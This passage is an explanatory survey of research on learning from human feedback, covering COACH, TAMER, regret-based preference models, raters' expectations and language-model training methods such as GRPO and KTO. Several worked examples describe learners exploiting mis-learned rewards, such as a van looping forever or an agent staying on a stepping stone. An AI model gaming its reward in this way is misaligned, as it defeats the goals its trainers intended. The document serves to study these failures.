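| 3 | Wall path | 6 | +4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Wall path | 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Wall path | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | Detour | 10 | −4 | 0 | 1.3 |

By run 6 the detour has the higher average, so the dog goes back to it, even though the owner was happy with the wall path. One scolding corrects the averages, but if the owner had stopped giving feedback after run 5, the dog would have kept taking the detour.

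After run 5, the detour's average includes baselines of 2 and 6, and the wall path's average includes baselines of 6, 10 and 10. They differ because the dog took different routes at different stages of training. The pooled baseline therefore depends on the route, so the proof no longer applies. COACH avoids this by using each signal once, soon after the trainer gives it. The zeros on runs 4 and 5 leave its preferences unchanged.

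Picking the highest number can work. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the best action always has the highest advantage if the learner keeps up with the changes. For a dog that always takes the wall path, the current advantages are −8, −4 and 0, and the wall path has the highest.

### The robot that moved when praised for staying

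The COACH experiment used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. A co-author trained it with a games controller that could send +1, +4 or −1. It learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, such as following the ball or backing away from it. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train.

TAMER, which predicts the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction, learned only the three simpler behaviours. For one of the other two, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave +4 for the whole sequence, which is too long for TAMER to assign credit across. The other required the robot to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, but TAMER lost part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder.

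MacGlashan and colleagues then created a situation where TAMER reliably unlearned good behaviour. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it moved forward.

The single reward was much smaller than the total TAMER had learned to predict for staying. If TAMER predicted 6 for staying and 4 for moving, a +1 for staying could pull the first prediction halfway to 1, leaving it at 3.5, below the 4 predicted for moving. The dog's relapse works the same way, with faint praise in place of silence. The version of TAMER that Shah and colleagues describe learns nothing from silence, so faint praise could harm it but silence would not.

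This shows how unlearning can happen, but because the trainer gave the weak reward on purpose, it doesn't show how often trainers' changing expectations cause the same failure. The robot results also come from one expert who knew how COACH worked and deliberately tapered and scaled the feedback.

The baseline proof may not apply to this robot, either. To speed up learning, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that adjusts the preference for an action directly. In the textbook form of this rule, only the preference for the action just taken changes. Suppose a dog runs through the flower bed 90% of the time and takes the detour otherwise, and its feedback is the plain value of each action, 2 for the flower bed and 6 for the detour. Its preference for the flower bed would rise by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and its preference for the detour by only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Subtracting the correct baseline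 of 2.4 from the feedback makes the average changes −0.36 and +0.36. An inaccurate expectation could therefore lead this kind of learner to favor the worse action.

### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot relied on hand-built detectors for the ball and the cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced such detectors with a neural network that worked from raw images of the video game Minecraft. Two of the authors trained the program, Deep COACH, to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Training for each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals.

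Deep TAMER and a version of the original COACH were also trained for comparison. Deep TAMER learned to reach the block but often stopped on patrol. The original COACH did badly at both tasks and sometimes got stuck repeating one action, whatever feedback it received. Deep COACH prevents this by keeping the probabilities of its actions closer together, so a few feedback signals are enough to change which action is most likely.

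Deep COACH departs from the theory in two ways. First, it always takes its most likely action, because trainers find random behaviour hard to follow. The proof averages over all the actions the policy might take, but a learner that takes only the most likely one gets no feedback on the others. Second, it stores each signal with up to ten steps that led to it, and learns from it repeatedly. It corrects for changes in how likely those actions are, but not for changes in the trainer's baseline, so it could have the same pooling problem as the dog.

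Late in the patrol task, Deep COACH sometimes cut across the room, which Arumugam and colleagues attribute to learning from stored signals. A few more updates usually fixed the problem, whereas Deep TAMER sometimes lost a behaviour permanently.

Trainers gave feedback less often as Deep COACH improved, as expected if they report advantages. But early feedback in the gold-block task was overwhelmingly negative. As in the kitchen game, an imbalance between positive and negative feedback doesn't rule out advantages, but a simpler explanation is that the trainers were comparing the agent with the behaviour they wanted.

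### When the trainer reports something else

MacGlashan and colleagues had already used simulated trainers to test what happens when a program misreads its feedback. The learner had to cross a grid while avoiding a row of bad squares. When the trainer gave advantages as feedback, COACH did best, and 29% of the runs with a simplified TAMER never reached the goal in 100 attempts. When the trainer gave +1 for every correct action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, and a standard reward-maximiser failed because it kept collecting positive feedback instead of finishing. When feedback came only from the goal and the bad squares, the reward-maximiser did well, and COACH needed a long trace to behave reasonably.

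Shah and colleagues also found that COACH has no discount factor, so it counts later rewards in full. Suppose going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. If the discount factor γ is below 0.6, going right is better, since 4 + 10γ is then less than 10. COACH would still learn to go left if the trainer reported rewards. The missing discount can also lead it to a poor policy when the trainer marks actions as right or wrong. Shah and colleagues accept the original argument that COACH converges when the trainer reports advantages.

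Shah and colleagues' own version, episodic COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γ^t and keeps a trace that doesn't fade until the episode ends. If the trainer gives rewards, the feedback that follows an action adds up to an estimate of its Q-value. If the trainer gives advantages, later signals average zero, so the long trace adds noise but no bias. They prove that episodic COACH converges with both kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum.

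They also prove convergence for a trainer who gives 1 for each correct action and 0 for each wrong one, but the proof assumes the signals never stop. If reaching the goal ends the episode and γ = 0.9, a dog three steps away collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 by going there, but 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, by stepping forwards and backwards forever. Episodic COACH learned well with this feedback in the simulated grid, so this loop does not always appear, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

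### Live trainers in 2025

These simulations don't show what people report. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed scores from 50 people who each guided agents through three video games for 5 or 10 minutes per game. The trainers gave continuous scores between −1 and +1 while they watched. Near-identical behaviour often got very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen think trainers first rewarded an agent for exploring and later expected it to pursue the goal.

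Their plots don't show whether scores fell as the agents improved, so inattention or random noise could explain much of the variation. Ji and Chen ran a better test by changing which scores the program compared. They had it compare only scores given within the same five seconds, on the assumption that a trainer's standard hardly changes in that time. When they allowed comparisons across the whole session, performance dropped. Noise that was equally strong throughout the session would affect close and distant comparisons equally, so the drop suggests that trainers' standards did drift.

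Comparing nearby scores removes slow drift but doesn't convert advantages into values. If the dog turns from the flower bed onto the lawn (+4) and then trots across it (0), the program learns that turning is better than trotting, although both are steps on the same route.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled the learner's history directly. Sixty people supervised a robot arm as it tried to put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could push the arm if it was going wrong. The robot was scripted to succeed 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% of the time for the other half, but they thought it was learning from them.

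| | Good robot | Poor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

People also stepped in earlier with the good robot, unless its movements were deliberately misleading. Wang and colleagues had predicted that people would trust a good robot and so give it more time. They suggest that people expected more of the good robot and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt.

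Fatigue is another possible explanation, since the poor robot needed 48 corrections and the good one only 16. But people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which is hard to explain if they were getting tired.

This supports the idea that feedback depends on the learner's usual behaviour, as in the virtual-dog experiment. But the effect is modest. People still corrected almost 89% of the poor robot's failures, which they had every reason to expect. A person who reacted only to surprises would have left most of them uncorrected. People may keep correcting expected failures for longer than they would keep scolding the robot for them, because a correction changes the outcome as well as expressing a judgement.

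### What has replaced COACH

COACH is still a standard reference for feedback that depends on the learner's policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to other training signals, and argues that any signal measured against the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

Newer systems for live training mostly use feedback in other ways. GUIDE, the 2024 system that supplied the data for Ji and Chen, adds the trainer's scores directly to the game's own reward. It also trains a model to predict the scores, so that learning can continue after the trainer leaves. Ji and Chen replaced that model with one that learns from their five-second comparisons. Their version did better than GUIDE in all three games with feedback from the 15 trainers who had scored highest on cognitive tests, but slightly worse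 in one game with feedback from all 50. A version in which the models of all 50 trainers voted did best, and in two games it beat rewards designed by experts.

Other systems still pool feedback. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Advise and uses counts of praise minus blame. If trainers praise an action when it is an improvement and later scold the same action, these counts will combine feedback given relative to different baselines, as the dog's averages did.

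*CueLearner* (2025) has trainers choose from a few options to indicate how the learner should change its action, instead of giving scores. The owner of the flower-bed dog could signal "further left" without deciding whether the detour deserves praise.

A bigger change has been to show people two recorded clips and ask which is better. As Zhang and colleagues note, this can require human judgments on as little as 1% of the learner's actions, although comparing two clips may take more effort than pressing a button.

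## Choices between two behaviours, from 2022

A rater who compares two recorded clips only has to say which is better, not how much praise each deserves. A strict rater and a lenient one can make the same choice, so comparisons seem to avoid the problem of raters having different zero points. But a program that learns from the choices still has to assume what the raters were comparing, and until 2022 nearly all such programs made the same assumption.

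### Summed reward and regret

The standard assumption, which Paul Christiano and colleagues made popular in 2017, is that raters tend to choose the clip that contains more reward:

P(rater chooses clip 1) = logistic(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)

The logistic function turns the difference into a probability. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. The program is not given these rewards, so it searches for the rewards that would make the recorded choices most likely. Researchers call the result a reward model. A learner is then trained to collect as much of this learned reward as possible.

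Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the second, a car about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a scrape and 100 for a crash. The first clip then totals 0 and the second −5, so raters who compare sums would choose the first clip more than 99% of the time, even though its car is about to crash.

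Knox and colleagues propose that raters choose the clip with less regret. If luck plays no part, the formulas are

regret of a clip = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

P(rater chooses clip 1) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

V* is the value of a situation if the learner behaves as well as possible from then on. The car heading for the wall starts with a value of 0 and ends with a value of −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The other car starts with a value of −5 because a scrape is the best outcome still possible, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. Raters who compare regret would choose the second car's escape.

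The two models agree if both clips start in the same place and run until the task is over, because nothing is left to forecast. They differ on clips that show only part of the task, which are most of the clips raters see in this kind of work.

### The delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van drives around a grid of 100 squares. In the game, reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and each step on ordinary road costs $1. Brick roads and roadblocks add further costs, and coins earn a small amount. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

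Each model's score was its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The summed reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model had a loss of 0.57. These three losses correspond to giving the person's choice a probability of roughly 50%, 54% and 57%. Participants could also answer that two clips were equally good, and no model can score better than 0.69 on those answers, which makes both models look a little worse than they are. Even so, the regret model left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

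The gap mattered more when a program had to learn the rewards from the choices. With many choices, both models led to nearly perfect driving, but with few choices, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues collected some of the comparisons only to help the summed-reward model, which without them produced driving worse than random movement.

The experimenters in this study taught participants the rewards. This made the test possible, since nobody can calculate regret without knowing the rewards, but it may also have encouraged participants to think about the van's final score. Raters outside the laboratory have to rely on their own sense of what is good, so it's harder to check which model fits them.

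### Looking ahead without a baseline

The car example shows that raters should look ahead, but not that they subtract anything. A rater who adds the reward so far to the expected future reward would give the car heading for the wall −100 and the escaping car −5, and so would also choose the escape. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a model of this kind in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. In their model, a choice reports value, because raters add their own forecast of the future to the reward in the clip.

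The clips have to start in different places to distinguish this from regret. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives 50, so a van n steps away has a value of 50 − n. Van A starts close to the destination and drives three steps away from it, while van B starts far away and drives three steps towards it.

| | Van A | Van B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the destination | 4 steps, then 7 | 15 steps, then 12 |
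| Summed reward | −3 | −3 |
| Reward so far plus future reward | 40 | 35 |
| Regret | 6 | 0 |

A rater who reports value would choose van A because it will still arrive sooner, while one who compares each van with what it could have done would choose van B.

Knox and colleagues found that the change in value from the start to the end of a clip affected people's choices even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward (the correlation was at least 0.3). But that test combined the starting value with the final value, so it can't show whether people subtracted the starting value or only cared about where the van ended up.

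If both clips start in the same place, V*(start) appears in both regrets and cancels. So does any other baseline that depends only on the starting point, just as a shared baseline cancels in COACH's average update. A rater who expected a terrible run and one who expected a perfect run would then choose the same clip, provided they agree about the future. These comparisons are convenient for finding out which clip is better, but they can't show whether people subtract an expectation.

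### Regret and luck

Regret resembles a prediction error in the van game because nothing there is random. With luck involved, Knox and colleagues define regret using the average result of each action:

regret of a clip = sum over its steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

Q* is the value of taking action a and then behaving as well as possible. Unlike Q*, a prediction error includes luck and is measured against what someone expected.

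Suppose a man usually buys a lottery ticket that costs €2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning €1 million. Buying a ticket loses €1 on average, so the best policy is not to buy. The table shows what different raters would report about him if they knew his habit.

| What the rater reports | Buys and wins | Buys and loses | Doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | +999,998 | −2 | 0 |
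| Prediction error | +999,999 | −1 | +1 |
| Advantage over his usual behaviour | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If two people make the same bad bet and only one wins, a rater who reports regret gives them the same score, because their decisions were equally bad. A rater who reports prediction error scores the winner higher, because the win was better than expected. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the experimenter asks.

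Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, separate luck from the baseline with a third model, the change in expected return:

change in expected return = sum of rewards + V*(end) − V*(start)

This is the total prediction error of a rater who expected the best possible behaviour. Like surprise, it increases with good luck, but like regret, it does not depend on the learner's habits. In the van game it equals regret with the sign reversed, so the 2022 result supports both equally.

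A program can learn more about risk from raters who ignore luck. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has equal chances of losing 10 and winning W, so it is worth taking only if W is more than 10. Raters who always choose the better outcome prefer a winning gamble to the safe action and the safe action to a losing gamble, whether W is 9 or 11, so their choices don't reveal whether the gamble is worth taking. Raters who always choose the clip with less regret prefer the gamble if W is 11 and the safe action if W is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses. Real raters aren't perfectly consistent, and how often they change their minds gives a program further information about the size of W.

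Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for summed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates raters who follow the change in expected return. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between summed reward and regret that assumes less about what raters know. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to text.

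### Using an advantage as reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that if raters choose by regret, a program that assumes they choose by summed reward learns advantages, measured against the best policy, instead of rewards. The program fits a number to each action so that the totals explain the choices, and advantages are the numbers that explain regret-based choices. It then adds up these advantages as if they were rewards.

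Using advantages as the reward is surprisingly harmless if they are exact. The best action always scores zero and the others score less, so no route can total more than zero, and a learner can reach zero only by taking the best action every time. The discount factor doesn't matter, because accepting a loss now never leads to a future gain. Using these advantages is also a case of reward shaping with V* as the potential, and in simulations they helped a learner improve faster than the true reward did.

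Choices between clips of equal length can't be used to tell whether the learned advantages are all too high or too low. Adding 1 to every step of two three-step clips adds 3 to both totals, so the difference stays the same. The learned advantages may therefore be off by a constant, and the highest one in each situation may not be zero.

Suppose a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step back has −2, because the van wastes that step and needs another to recover. If the program's numbers are all 1.5 too high, a step forward gets +1.5 and a step back gets −0.5. Driving forward and back then adds 1 per lap, so the van keeps doing it and never arrives. The early experiments with praise had the same positive circuit, but here the raters gave no praise.

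If the numbers are all 3 too low, the van has the opposite problem. Five good steps to the destination add up to −15. Suppose leaving the parcel with a neighbour ends the task at once and has an advantage of −10. With the same error it totals −13, so the van leaves the parcel with the neighbour. A van that takes the action with the highest number, as a TAMER learner would, drives to the destination in both cases.

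*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* tests this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated raters who followed regret. It compares a learner that added up the learned advantages with one that always took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. The researchers had used the highest total that any loop could earn to predict which learner would do better. A positive total makes the adding learner avoid ending the task, and a negative total makes it seek an ending, either of which can help or hurt depending on the task. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both learners were close to perfect.

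One remedy is to let some clips run past the end of the task, with the reward there fixed at zero. This gives the program a fixed reference point, and it moved the highest advantages closer to zero, though not all the way. The paper suggests that the standard method may work so well because using advantages as reward usually does little harm. But it warns that the bias towards seeking or avoiding an ending is common enough that designers shouldn't rely on this.

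### Using a value as reward

If raters look ahead without subtracting a baseline, the same mistake can be much worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an example of three situations. A learner spends most of its time in an ordinary situation with no reward. With some effort it can reach a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step, and from there a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, it has to start again.

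Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and leaving the ordinary situation takes 100 steps on average. A full round then takes about 102 steps and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. The table shows the value of each situation relative to the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary situation | Stepping stone | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward per step | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

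The stepping stone has a high value because the goal is only one step away. If a program mistakes value for reward, the learner can collect 18.6 on every step by staying on the stepping stone. A full round earns 18.6 + 19.8 = 38.4 in 102 steps, or less than 0.4 per step. So the learner stays on the stepping stone and earns a true reward of −1 forever, which is the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method can produce this error. If raters compare single steps from the same situation and look ahead correctly, and the program attaches rewards to situations, it learns the value plus a constant, given enough data. They also show that mixing even a little value into the reward can be enough if the goal gives a large reward and is hard to reach again.

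An advantage would not cause this problem. Staying on the stepping stone has an advantage of about −1.19, because it loses 1 in reward and delays the next round by a step, while moving on to the goal has an advantage of 0. But a rater who compares those two actions makes the same choice whether they report value or advantage, because the baseline cancels. The learner's behaviour can therefore depend on whether the program assigns its numbers to situations or to actions, and on whether anything forces the best action's number to be zero.

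### What the rater thinks will happen next

Raters who look ahead can be wrong about the future. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure on the right. A rater who wrongly thinks the robot can leave through the left edge and reappear on the right will choose a clip in which it moves left. A program built on the assumption that raters understand the grid will infer from this choice that something on the left is valuable.

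Their model estimates the rater's forecasts separately from the rewards. In a simulation with two raters who had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls, the program recovered the same rewards from both. But it needed about 15,000 choices for a grid of only 25 squares, which is a lot for people to make. Comparing clips that end in the same place needs fewer choices, because the raters' forecasts then cancel out.

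A rater can also be wrong about what the learner will do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, revised in 2026, replace the best policy in the regret model with the policy that the rater thinks the learner will have after training:

P(rater chooses clip 1) = logistic(sum of A_belief in clip 1 − sum of A_belief in clip 2)

A_belief is the advantage of each action, assuming the learner then behaves as the rater imagines. A rater who imagines perfect behaviour follows the regret model. A rater who imagines the learner's present behaviour uses the same baseline as COACH. A rater who thinks about what the learner could become is like the puppy's owner.

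This matters for the dog that sets off along the wall but always jumps into the flower bed halfway. A rater who imagines a perfect dog would prefer its first step to be along the wall, but one who knows the habit would prefer a first step onto the lawn. Dandekar and colleagues' example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for one that drifts.

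They argue that raters should judge by what the learner will be able to do after training. In a simplified setting, they prove that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the learner loses at most δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the learner could lose up to 20 from an error of 2.

They also simulated learners that moved at random some of the time on a grid with a cliff. In most of these cases, the learner had a higher average return when the simulated rater knew how often it moved at random. A learner that never moved at random averaged 7.92 with a rater who knew this and 3.47 with one who thought half its moves were random. When half the moves were random, the average was −7.36 with a rater who knew this and −8.45 with one who assumed perfect control. But when 10% of moves were random, the learner did better with a rater who overestimated its control than with an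 accurate one (3.11 against 1.47).

### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about a learner change people's choices. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a self-driving car that drove well, a video of one that drifted across lanes and crashed, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, for example by overtaking a slow driver or staying behind.

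The researchers recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention checks. They randomly dropped eight of these to make the groups equal, which left 138 people, or 46 per group. People who had seen the bad driver chose caution more than those who had seen the good one (p = 0.015). The effect size was 0.31, which the researchers call small. In a random pair with one person from each of these groups, the one who had seen the bad driver's crashes would lean more towards caution about two times in three. People who had seen no video did not differ significantly from either group.

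The researchers analysed only answers in which people said they were extremely confident, to exclude careless ones. But the videos may also have changed how confident people felt, in which case the groups' remaining answers would not be fully comparable. The crash video might also have made people more nervous about driving in general. Participants who saw it did write more negatively about the car's skills, but showing some people the same crash by an unrelated car would be a better check.

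If the effect is real, it shows that people's forecasts affect their choices, but not that they subtract what they expected of the car. Both clips in a pair followed the same route, so the starting value should mostly cancel out. The belief matters because it makes overtaking seem more or less dangerous, and a rater who reports value would react in the same way. In the virtual-dog experiment, by contrast, people scored a single step, so a lower expectation could raise the score directly.

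Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of the learner's current behaviour before they choose. They warn that a company could also select the examples to push raters towards the answers it wants.

### Training the raters

Designers can also try to get people to choose the way a model assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery van by displaying each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen, training people to choose by one of them, or changing only the question. To encourage people to choose by summed reward, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage people to choose by regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making". They also trained some people on the van game and then tested them on a new game with a spaceship and different rewards.

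The table shows how often each model correctly predicted people's choices, first in the group without the intervention and then in the group with it.

| Intervention | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

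About 40 people per group were tested with the number displayed, but the other rows come from only nine or ten per group. Without any intervention, regret was the better predictor every time, by 7 to 15 percentage points, which supports the 2022 result. People who had learned to choose by regret also agreed with the rule more than those who had learned to choose by summed reward (6.3 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale).

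Training towards regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. The researchers suspect that people were tired, since they had to learn two games and a harder calculation. People's choices had also been close to regret from the start, so there was less room for improvement.

The regret training taught people to choose the path with the "biggest possible final score", meaning the reward so far plus the most the van could still earn. That score is a value rather than a regret, because the researchers left out the starting value, which would have cancelled since both clips started in the same place. The training results therefore show that people can learn to look ahead, but they don't show whether people can learn to subtract a baseline.

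Following the assumed model more closely didn't always help the program. People trained to use summed reward made choices that fitted the model much better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to good driving less often than rewards learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to the limits of the summed-reward model, under which choices between equal-length clips can't show whether every reward is too high or too low.

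Only one of the experiments included luck. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so entering one was worth the risk far from the destination but not close to it. One group of ten was asked which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage answers based on regret. Another was asked which path they would "prefer to start with", to encourage answers based on the change in expected return, which counts a lucky exit. Neither question moved answers significantly towards the intended model, and the second moved them towards regret instead.

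Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could ask both kinds of question on purpose and combine the answers. People who judge outcomes can tell a program that winning the lottery is better than losing, and people who judge decisions can tell it not to buy the ticket.

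## Ratings and choices used to train language models

People who rate a chatbot's answers need to allow for less luck than people who judge a lottery ticket or a van in a tunnel. They read a prompt, then choose the better of two answers, score one answer, or click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A training program turns these judgments into numbers and adjusts the language model to write answers that get higher numbers. If raters judge answers relative to what they expected, the harm depends on which judgments the program compares with each other.

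### Where the expectation cancels

Suppose a rater's feeling about an answer is its quality q minus the quality b that they expected for that prompt. When they compare two answers to the same prompt, the difference is

(q₁ − b) − (q₂ − b) = q₁ − q₂

If two answers have qualities of 7 and 6, the usual logistic formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks the better one, whether they expected a quality of 2 or 9.

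The same thing happens when a program scores several answers to one prompt against each other. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the formula that a popular algorithm called GRPO uses:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose a rater expects a quality of 5 and scores answers relative to that expectation. Answers with qualities of 4, 6 and 8 then get scores of −1, +1 and +3. The average score is +1, so the differences from it are −2, 0 and +2. A rater with no expectations would produce the same differences. Dividing them by the standard deviation also removes any stretching of the scale, so doubling every score doesn't change the result.

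This works only if the same b applies to every answer in the comparison. If three raters with different expectations score one answer each, subtracting the group average leaves the differences between their expectations in the scores. Raters must also simply subtract their expectation from the answer's value. If disappointments count 2.25 times as much as pleasant surprises, as in prospect theory, the gap between the answers worth 7 and 6 is 1 for a rater who expected 5 and 2.25 for one who expected 10. Both prefer the better answer, but the formula gives 73% for the first rater and 90% for the second.

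How the program uses the scores also matters. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that the training behind ChatGPT and similar models treats each answer as a separate decision and doesn't add up scores over a conversation. As in TAMER, the program only has to find the answer that scores highest, so an advantage works as well as a reward.

### Where it does not cancel

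Thumbs-up clicks come one at a time, from different people in different months. A company might collect two for the same prompt, one before and one after it releases a better model that raises users' expectations.

| | Quality | User expected | Difference | Click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, in January | 6 | 4 | +2 | Thumbs-up |
| Answer B, in June | 7 | 8 | −1 | Thumbs-down |

Any rater who saw the two answers side by side would tend to choose B. But a program that pools the clicks learns to write A, and more clicks of the same kind only reinforce this.

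Pooling can also go wrong within a single month. If paying customers get answers of quality 8 and expect 8, while free users get 5 and expect 4, the free model gets better feedback. Expectations also vary by prompt. A user who asks for a capital city expects a 9 and may be annoyed by an 8, while a user who asks for a difficult proof expects a 3 and may be delighted with a 5. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could learn a separate baseline for each one, but only if the data include several answers per prompt, which clicks from ordinary use rarely provide.

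When a company assigns raters to answers at random, differences in their strictness become noise that averages out. The company can't go back and randomize assignments from past months.

### A reference point inside the loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a training method for thumbs-up data and named it after Kahneman and Tversky. KTO starts with two copies of a language model, trains one (π) and freezes the other (π_ref). For an answer y to a prompt x, it computes

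r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

This is zero if both copies are equally likely to write the answer, and positive if training has made it more likely. KTO then assigns a value to each answer:

value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

Here σ is the logistic function, β controls how quickly it flattens, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good and bad answers. The loss is the average difference between each answer's weight and its value, so training pushes r up for good answers and down for bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the logistic function because prospect theory's curve made training numerically unstable.

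The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the two copies, which is the average r of the answers the trained copy would write. Suppose β and the weights are 1, a good answer has an r of 2, and z₀ is 0.5. The answer's value is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. If training raised r to 2 by making a whole class of answers more likely, both good and bad, z₀ might also rise to 2, and the value would fall to 0.5. To keep the value high, the model has to learn what makes the good answer better than its other answers.

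Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages r over these pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. Every example in the batch shares this estimate.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, mostly against DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the results. KTO did at least as well as DPO at every size, and its lead was significant for two of the three Llama models. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when trained with KTO and 40.0% when trained with DPO. Removing the reference point from KTO lowered the model's score to 49.5%.

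The weights that worked best don't match prospect theory well. By default, good and bad answers count equally. After adjusting for how many there are of each, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones. When they instead gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, which is close to the loss aversion in Kahneman and Tversky's gambles, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They add that weighting bad answers more heavily may suit tasks such as preventing toxic text.

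The researchers created most of the thumbs-up data in these tests by taking existing comparisons and labelling the winner good and the loser bad. The original judge had seen both answers to the same prompt, so any expectation that applied to both had already cancelled out. The results therefore show that KTO can learn from separate labels, but not that it works with labels from people whose expectations differ.

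### A moving reference point, and regret

*Humanline*, which shares an author with *KTO*, adds another part of prospect theory, that people tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They might treat a 20% chance of the top prize as if it were 30%. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why models usually learn more from answers they have just written ("online" training) than from a fixed collection ("offline" training). They argue that fresh answers are closer to what a person thinks the model can produce.

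Liu and colleagues make two changes to existing methods such as DPO, KTO and GRPO. Every few steps, the program replaces the frozen copy with a recent version of the trained one. It also limits the ratio of the two copies' probabilities for each piece of text to between 0.22 and 4.48. Liu and colleagues update the frozen copy because the standard for judging a model changes as the model does, much as a trainer's expectations keep up with a learner.

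In tests on following instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained online beat a frontier model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as one trained offline did. With the two changes, offline training matched online training, and for GRPO it was more than six times faster. Most of the improvement came from the moving copy. In a maths test, a smaller model got 59.3% of problems right whether it collected new answers constantly or 64 times less often. The method needs good data to start with, and in the maths test, updating the frozen copy at every step made training collapse.

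*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* starts from regret instead. Its method, RePO, estimates the regret of a step in an answer as

regret ≈ −α × [log(π/π_ref) for this step + average of log(π/μ) over the later steps]

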